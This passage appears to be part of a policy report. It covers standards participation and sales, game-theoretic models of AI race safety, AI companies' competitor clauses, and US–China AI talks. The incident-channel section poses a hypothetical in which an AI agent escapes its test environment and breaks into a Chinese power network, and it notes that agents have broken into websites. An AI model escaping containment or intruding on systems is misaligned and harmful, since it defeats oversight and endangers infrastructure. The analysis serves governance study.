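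The term *a* controls for alliances, old debts and political friendship. If Pakistan favours Huawei in everything, that preference can't be mistaken for an effect of the company's work on standards. For Pakistan, the estimate then depends only on whether it favours Huawei *more* in technologies where Huawei had a larger part in writing the standard.

Researchers should run the model with and without *C*. If *β* is positive without *C* but falls to about zero once they add price and delivery, participation probably works by lowering prices or speeding up delivery. If *β* stays positive, buyers may be responding to reputation, or to something in the standard that suits one supplier. If *β* is close to zero in both runs, participation probably has little effect on sales.

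Companies work hardest on standards for technologies they are already good at, so a study needs something that changes participation but has no other effect on sales. The American restrictions on Huawei in 2019 only partly meet this requirement. They made American engineers leave some working groups and not others, but they also cut Huawei off from American chips, which affected its products directly. Researchers could leave Huawei out and see whether other companies gained sales in the technologies whose working groups Americans had left.

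Meeting locations might offer a better way to test whether standards affect what other countries buy. A 3GPP meeting in Gothenburg is easier and cheaper to attend for a small Swedish company than for a small Indian one, and the location has no other obvious connection with what an operator in Ghana buys three years later. Large companies attend wherever the meeting is, so this method would mostly measure the effect for smaller ones. Another method could compare ISO and IEC proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed.

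Researchers would also have to treat technologies with one common standard separately from those with competing standards, because a buyer facing competing standards chooses a standard and a supplier at the same time. Countries have made few such choices and often copied their neighbours, so 13 Latin American adoptions of one television standard are much less informative than 13 independent decisions.

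The hardest part of the study would be getting data on the bids. The World Bank publishes bidders' names and prices for many of the large contracts it finances. Contracts that come with Chinese loans often have no competing bidders, so the study would have the least data on the purchases that most worry US officials.

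## Whether competition makes AI development less safe

Advocates of an American lead and advocates of an agreement with China both assume that close competition gives developers a reason to skip precautions. Formal models of technology races show the conditions under which a lead or an agreement would make development safer. There is less evidence about how real developers behave, and much of it concerns competition between American companies.

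### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

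A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ:

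1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so its payoff would be about *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. Undercutting therefore pays whenever *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can while still winning, and it can win with any safety level up to Δ/*e*. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (*e*), capped at 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

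| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

The table gives some support to both sides. Starting from the first row, either doubling the lead or halving the enmity alone cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But a policy can change both. In the last row, the lead is 50% larger than in the first, yet the chance of disaster is slightly higher because enmity has also risen.

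Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation. If the United States is ahead, that means how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. Chip controls may widen the American lead, but talk of "global dominance" probably makes losing look worse to China. The formula is the same whichever country is ahead, so it gives no reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. The claim that an American lead would be safer needs a separate argument about how the two governments would behave.

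The model also assumes that winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader uses all of its spare lead for safety. If governments or companies want a wide margin for its own sake, as the people Qian interviewed in Washington seemed to, a lead will produce less safety than the formula predicts.

### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the leader's safety still depends on its lead over second place, but a close second becomes more likely. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ equals the enmity and the teams know everyone's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

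Their most surprising result is about information. For two teams, their formulas give these average risks:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams have the least reason to take risks when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. If each team also knows the other's capability, a strong leader takes risks too when its competitor is close behind. Which of these last two cases is worse depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how widely their capabilities vary.

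### Luck, secrecy and frustrated followers

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, although research usually involves some luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck by making state *i*'s chance of beating state *j*

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ)))

where *k* is capability minus safety and *m* is what they call decisiveness. If *m* is 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If *m* is 50, it wins more than 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the public-information case turns into the formula of Armstrong and colleagues.

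More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states are more tempted to skip a test when a small gain in speed settles the outcome. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes a race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. In less decisive races, openness is safer because a state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners on safety.

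The researchers give the missile race of the 1950s as an example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States hurried to build missiles instead of giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers' example of the opposite problem is the launch of the satellite Sputnik, a public demonstration that showed Washington the race was close and made it speed up. These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't test the model.

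The losing state can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which both states affect the overall risk, each state invested less in safety because it got less of the benefit. This seems closer to AI development than a race in which only the winner can do harm, since the losing state's AI system can still help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which countries learn more about a technology over time, and each can use it now or wait until it knows how to use it safely. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging country is too weak to have much chance of winning, that country holds back until it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk. But if enmity is high and the lagging country is fairly capable, it may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand. Closing the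 gap then lowers the risk, because that country can compete more safely.

This result weakens the case for a policy of keeping China slightly behind. Chinese developers are months behind the best American ones but clearly able to compete, which is roughly the position of the dangerous follower. A lead so large that Beijing gave up might be safe, and so might near-equality. If enmity is high, a small lead that American policy struggles to maintain could be the most dangerous of the three. However, the result holds only if waiting makes the technology safer and the follower can win without catching up first, and neither is certain for AI.

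In the same model, safety research can backfire. Suppose a new weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it, and both countries refuse to use it. If researchers halve the danger to 10% and both countries then use the weapon once, the combined risk rises from zero to 19%. Safety research still reduces the risk in a country that would have used the weapon anyway, so this isn't an argument against such research in general. But it does give some support to people who worry about sharing partial safety advances with a rival.

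### When competitors can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions only once. In practice, companies and governments can slow down, see whether a competitor follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge in this model advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

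In the simplest version the danger is constant once capability passes the safe level. Racing together then pays less than keeping pace with safety if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *λ* is the annual rate of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, and *α* − *β* is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety moves at half of top speed, both firms do better by pacing themselves once the danger exceeds about 10% a year.

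Both firms may still race at that point, because each has to consider what the other will do. Racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study when the danger is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can last, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. A public commitment could help in this middle range, but would do little when the danger is low, because each firm would want to break it.

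Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. The warnings about public information assume that everyone chooses once, so information about a close competitor can only provoke haste. Firms that can respond to each other also need that information to catch cheating. American companies' habit of using their best models internally for months therefore makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh had firms in mind, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

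Governments may care about more than profit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on the same scale. To simplify the game, suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone always wins.

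- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5.
- If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is worse than 0.5 if *C* is above about 2.3.
- If both race and the total risk is still 15%, each gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*. A state that paused while its rival raced would get only −0.15*C*.

So a government that thinks catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good should pause if it trusts its rival to pause. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because the danger remains if only one side pauses. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In the full model, Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the leader pauses and the follower races, and cases where both race even though they expect it to end badly. This last outcome is most likely when the follower is close behind the leader.

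The third line of the example also explains why players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". If a rival will cause the same danger whatever you do, the term 0.15*C* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Making leaders more afraid of AI would then not change their decisions, though it might change them a great deal if leaders believed that their own restraint would affect the rival's behaviour. The disagreement between these papers is therefore largely about whether restraint can be mutual.

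All these models assume that developers choose how careful to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that speed reduces safety even if nobody skips a test. If developers replace their AI systems twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more capable one arrives. A supporter of racing could reply that competition also brings in money for safety research, but that money would have to at least double the useful work done each month to make up for the lost time.

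### Simulation games and opinion polls

Some researchers have studied AI races through role-playing exercises instead of mathematical models. In one exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies and decide what to develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races tended to be destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements, though these were not always robust.

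The games are useful for finding problems that a two-player formula leaves out, such as a company whose interests differ from its government's. They are weak evidence of how often real races end badly, because the organisers wrote the rules, the players had nothing real to lose, and nobody ran matching games without competition. People who sign up for an exercise about AI risk may also expect a race and behave accordingly.

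In opinion polls, most Americans put AI safety ahead of speed. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development. Only 9% wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. In 2023 about 60% supported the institute's call for a six-month pause.

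These answers don't show what voters would accept in a race with China. Voters can want both safety rules and a US win, and they don't have to choose between them when asked about speed and safety. Pollsters would learn more by asking half the respondents about a pause that China also observed and the other half about a pause that China ignored.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

The most direct evidence of competitive pressure is in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies on which dangers a company will test for and what safeguards it will use. Two leading companies explain in theirs how their precautions depend on what competitors do.

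In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would publicly admit that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

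The clause has some logic, because blocking a dangerous request in ChatGPT prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from a competitor's model. The last condition also limits how far standards can fall, since OpenAI promises to remain more careful than the developer that provoked the change. But the clause still lets the least careful company lower the others' standards towards its own. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself, when it has a commercial reason to find that risk acceptable.

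In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the 2025 clause presumably still applies.

Anthropic changed its safety policy more. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The versions in force in 2025 kept this approach but said that Anthropic might revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

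Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that this situation has not yet arisen. The company now makes several promises that depend on competitors:

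| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, with delays if necessary |
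| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that the company's models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress.

The first promise is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, since Anthropic would use a lead to work on safety only for as long as the lead lasted. The company promises least in the situation in the table's last row, which is the one that people who worry about a race have in mind. It says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover. Readers may weigh that statement against the company's withdrawal of a firmer promise.

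Competition can also improve precautions. Under the third promise, a company that invents a cheap and effective safeguard puts pressure on Anthropic to adopt it. GovAI says that company frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so voluntary policies can eventually raise the minimum standard for everyone. Competition works best at spreading safeguards that cost little, because a company can copy them without falling behind.

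The frameworks show that companies expect competition to affect their precautions, but not how much less safe any particular model is. The evidence on that is mostly testimony. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to several prominent safety researchers who left OpenAI and other leading laboratories in 2024, saying that launch dates were taking precedence over safety. Former employees may have had other grievances, but they were in a position to know what their employers prioritized.

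Competition evidently still leaves a leading company some room to be careful, at least for weeks at a time. Anthropic postponed training its next model and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company said no incident had prompted the postponement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists other choices that cost the company money, including a delayed model and aggressive filters on biology questions.

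### Pressure from China and pressure from American rivals

These frameworks refer to competitors or other developers in general, so they don't show whether the companies worry more about China or about each other. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, which suggests that the companies worry more about each other.

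Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, so only the closest follower affects the leader's safety. If enmity differs, each follower limits the leader's safety to the lead over that follower divided by its enmity, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose complete safety would take an extra year, an American rival is two months behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival is eight months behind with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits safety to about 0.33 and the Chinese rival to about 0.67, so domestic competition constrains safety more. The Chinese rival would set the lower limit only if its enmity were more than four times the American rival's. That is possible, since the Chinese government may see an American victory as a threat to its security, while an American company would mostly lose customers and investors.

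Some of the pressure also appears to come from domestic competition. The researchers who left in 2024 complained about commercial launch dates before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and made Chinese AI a major worry in Washington. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators. American regulators can't bind Chinese developers, so their help would be of limited use if most of the pressure came from China.

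Competition with China may have little effect on how long a company tests its next model and still make Congress much less likely to require longer testing from all companies. Sacks and other officials cite Chinese progress when they oppose regulation, which leaves American companies to compete without common rules.

Chinese developers could also affect safeguards without reaching the frontier. Even a developer eight months behind could meet the condition in OpenAI's clause by releasing a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment to its safeguards, so outsiders should at least learn if it makes one.

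Several kinds of evidence could separate the two sources of pressure:

- **Testing times.** If companies disclosed when they began and finished safety tests, researchers could compare models launched just after a major Chinese release, such as Kimi K3, with those launched just after an American one. Shorter tests after Chinese releases would point to China. The comparison would need many launches, because companies also hurry for reasons of their own.
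- **Chip controls.** A new restriction can widen the lead over China without changing the distance between American companies. If those companies then took more care, China was probably part of the reason they had been rushing. If nothing changed, their domestic rivals were probably the main constraint. Washington's November rule on remote access to chips might provide such a test.
- **Common American rules.** Suppose Congress imposed the waiting period that Amodei proposed. If domestic competition were the main problem, companies should find the wait fairly easy to accept. If China were, they should soon ask for exemptions.
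- **Controlled games.** Organisers of a role-playing exercise could tell some teams, chosen at random, that their closest competitor was Chinese and tell others that it was American. If everything else was the same, any difference in how many tests the teams skipped would come from the competitor's nationality.

Internal records of launch decisions would be better evidence than any of these, because executives who argue for an earlier launch usually have to name the competitor they fear.

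## What talks between the United States and China have produced

A rule can bind AI developers in both countries only if the two governments agree to it. Their officials have held formal talks on AI since May 2024. By late November 2026, the talks had produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a less certain understanding about other military uses, a dialogue, and a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments often describe the same meeting differently, so the results that both have announced are the most certain.

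| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Known from one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First formal talks on AI | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | China: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US: both will call AI "super intelligence". China: both will work to prevent misuse |
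| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | US: humans will be involved in military decisions, and there will be "joint guardrails" |

### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva talks ended without a joint statement. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

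Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House said both leaders had affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

This narrow commitment covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it, so a president could make the final decision while relying on software to judge whether missiles were really on their way. It also required little of the United States, which had made human control its own policy in 2022. But China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, so any agreed language on the subject was new. The Pentagon expected China's arsenal to grow from about 500 warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030, and it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

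### The dialogue that began in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, according to SCMP (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Both governments spoke of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by it.

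The first round of the new dialogue took place in New York in September, during trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to China's Commerce Ministry. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that Chinese officials called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had held AI talks outside that mechanism in Geneva two years earlier.

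This arrangement gives AI a regular place in talks between very senior officials. It also makes people whose main job is the economy responsible for the subject, and ties it to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily stop too.

Observers link Washington's interest in talks to its position in the AI race, but they disagree about whether it felt behind or ahead. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident that the United States was ahead.

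### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and said the next round would be in November. Their descriptions were so similar that officials had probably agreed most of the wording in advance.

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Chinese officials went on calling it AI, both in the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and after the Shenzhen meeting two months later. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about other agreements that only the White House has reported.

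The leaders also wanted different things from cooperation. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with American chip controls, which are meant to guard against China. *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (PTI, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

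The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum but gave few details. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts would make relations more durable.

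Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Taiwanese newspaper, United Daily News, gave the date of the round as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin still described it as planned for that month. It isn't established whether the meeting went ahead, who attended or what came of it.

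### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the main result on American television the next day, and it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He described it in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
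- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

The three versions set different rules. Some warships have guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. The first version seems to forbid this, while the other two probably do not. The third might also allow a general to approve an attack and leave AI to choose every target.

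"Involved" is just as vague, since an officer with five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than an enemy. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's advice unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The United States is moving in the same direction. Five days after Xi left Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

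China's account of the meeting was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control", but it does not mention military use. This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The Lima statement therefore remains the firmer commitment, although it covers far fewer decisions.

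### What an incident channel needs

A telephone line for the incident channel is easy to set up, but the two governments need to settle four other things for the channel to be useful.

The United States and China first need to define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. A definition based on damage would be fairly clear, but the warning might come only after the damage, such as a blackout, had occurred. A definition based on a developer losing control of a system would produce earlier warnings, but also many about minor failures.

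Each government also needs a named contact who is available at any hour, understands the technology and can reach senior leaders quickly. Bessent and He can negotiate the arrangement, but neither is a suitable person to call at night about unusual network traffic. The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

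The third requirement is a duty to notify. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed settling which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if they don't. It also called for a common definition of "major risk". A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article isn't a formal Chinese offer, but it suggests that people close to the talks knew how much was still unsettled.

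Finally, a government must be able to show that what looks like an attack was an accident. This is probably the hardest requirement, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

### An AI agent in a Chinese power network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and gets into a Chinese power company's control network. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raises a similar case and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. OpenAI agents have already broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

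With a working channel, the response might go like this:

1. The American company notices that its agent has escaped, shuts it down and tells the US government which networks it entered.
2. The American contact decides that this meets the definition of an incident, even though nothing has broken, and calls the Chinese contact.
3. The caller gives the time of the break-in, the addresses of the computers that the agent used, and any software it left behind.
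4. Chinese engineers check these details against their own records and remove the software.
5. The two governments stay in contact until both are satisfied that the agent has stopped.

A spy agency that has secretly entered a power network wants to keep its access, so it has a strong reason not to reveal the break-in. An early American warning is therefore some evidence that the break-in was an accident. If Chinese engineers find it first, an American explanation is much less credible.

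A simple calculation shows how much difference a warning could make. Suppose Chinese officials would otherwise think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to warn them of 80% of accidents before they find out for themselves, but to reveal only 5% of deliberate attacks. If a warning comes, the chance that the break-in was deliberate is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 6%.

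If they discover the break-in without a warning, it is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

A reliable channel thus makes silence look more suspicious. This is dangerous, since the American government may be silent only because the company hasn't told it anything. California's SB 53, as signed, gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents to the state, which is far too slow for this purpose. For the channel between governments to work, companies need to report faster. OpenAI has called for secure lines between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure worldwide, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and these could also save time.

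Each side has good reasons to hold back. A full record of what the agent did could reveal how capable the company's model is and expose weaknesses in the power network that American intelligence agencies would have liked to keep for themselves. Chinese officials might not want to confirm that the agent got in. A warning also doesn't prove good faith, since an attacker could reveal one break-in to divert attention from another.

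Responsibility could also be hard to assign. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model and rented American servers to run the agent, neither government might know it was supposed to call. The channel would work best for accidents at large, well-monitored companies, which are also the most likely to own the most capable agents.

### What the agreements leave out

The two governments have announced no limits on how fast either country may develop AI. Before the September summit, Trump played down the need to slow AI development. In his published remarks in Washington and Shenzhen, Xi called for dialogue and human control but did not propose a limit.

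The talks have made little more progress on binding rules. In Shenzhen Trump repeated his opposition to international regulation of AI, yet after the meeting he said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but does not say what they were. Trump added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". These remarks leave room for some kind of agreement, but they come from one leader talking to reporters, and the Chinese account mentioned communication and coordination, not regulation.

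It isn't clear that either government has proposed shared verification to the other. The agreements so far give inspectors little to check, and a promise to keep humans involved would be very hard to verify from outside, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets.

### Whether rivalry rules out coordination

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips and on remote access to them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi still met, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes them holding hands and hugging briefly.

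The United States and China can therefore coordinate on some matters despite their rivalry. They created the dialogue and agreed on the channel while competing as hard as ever, and Bessent insisted that the race had "nothing to do" with the military understanding.

The record fits well with a weaker version of the claim, that rivalry may allow only agreements that don't affect the AI race. Neither government has given up any chips, models or development time. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they put on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

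Sceptics can go further and argue that the talks require little of either government and bind neither, while leaders get friendly headlines and each government describes the result in whatever way suits it at home. Events since 2024 give this view some support. The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, and the two governments announced no procedure for carrying out the nuclear statement. The new process also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge.

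Rivalry may not be the only reason there are no binding rules. Trump also opposes strict AI regulation because it might hurt the American economy, and he might reject a limit on development even if China had no AI industry. A president who favoured regulation at home could ask Beijing for more, even while facing the same Chinese competition. The talks under Trump can't show how much more Beijing would accept.

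An agreement that requires little of either side can still be useful. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 removed no missiles, but leaders used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain what their forces were doing. The AI channel's value will depend on whether either government uses it to report an embarrassing accident before the other discovers it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least name the people who will staff the channel.
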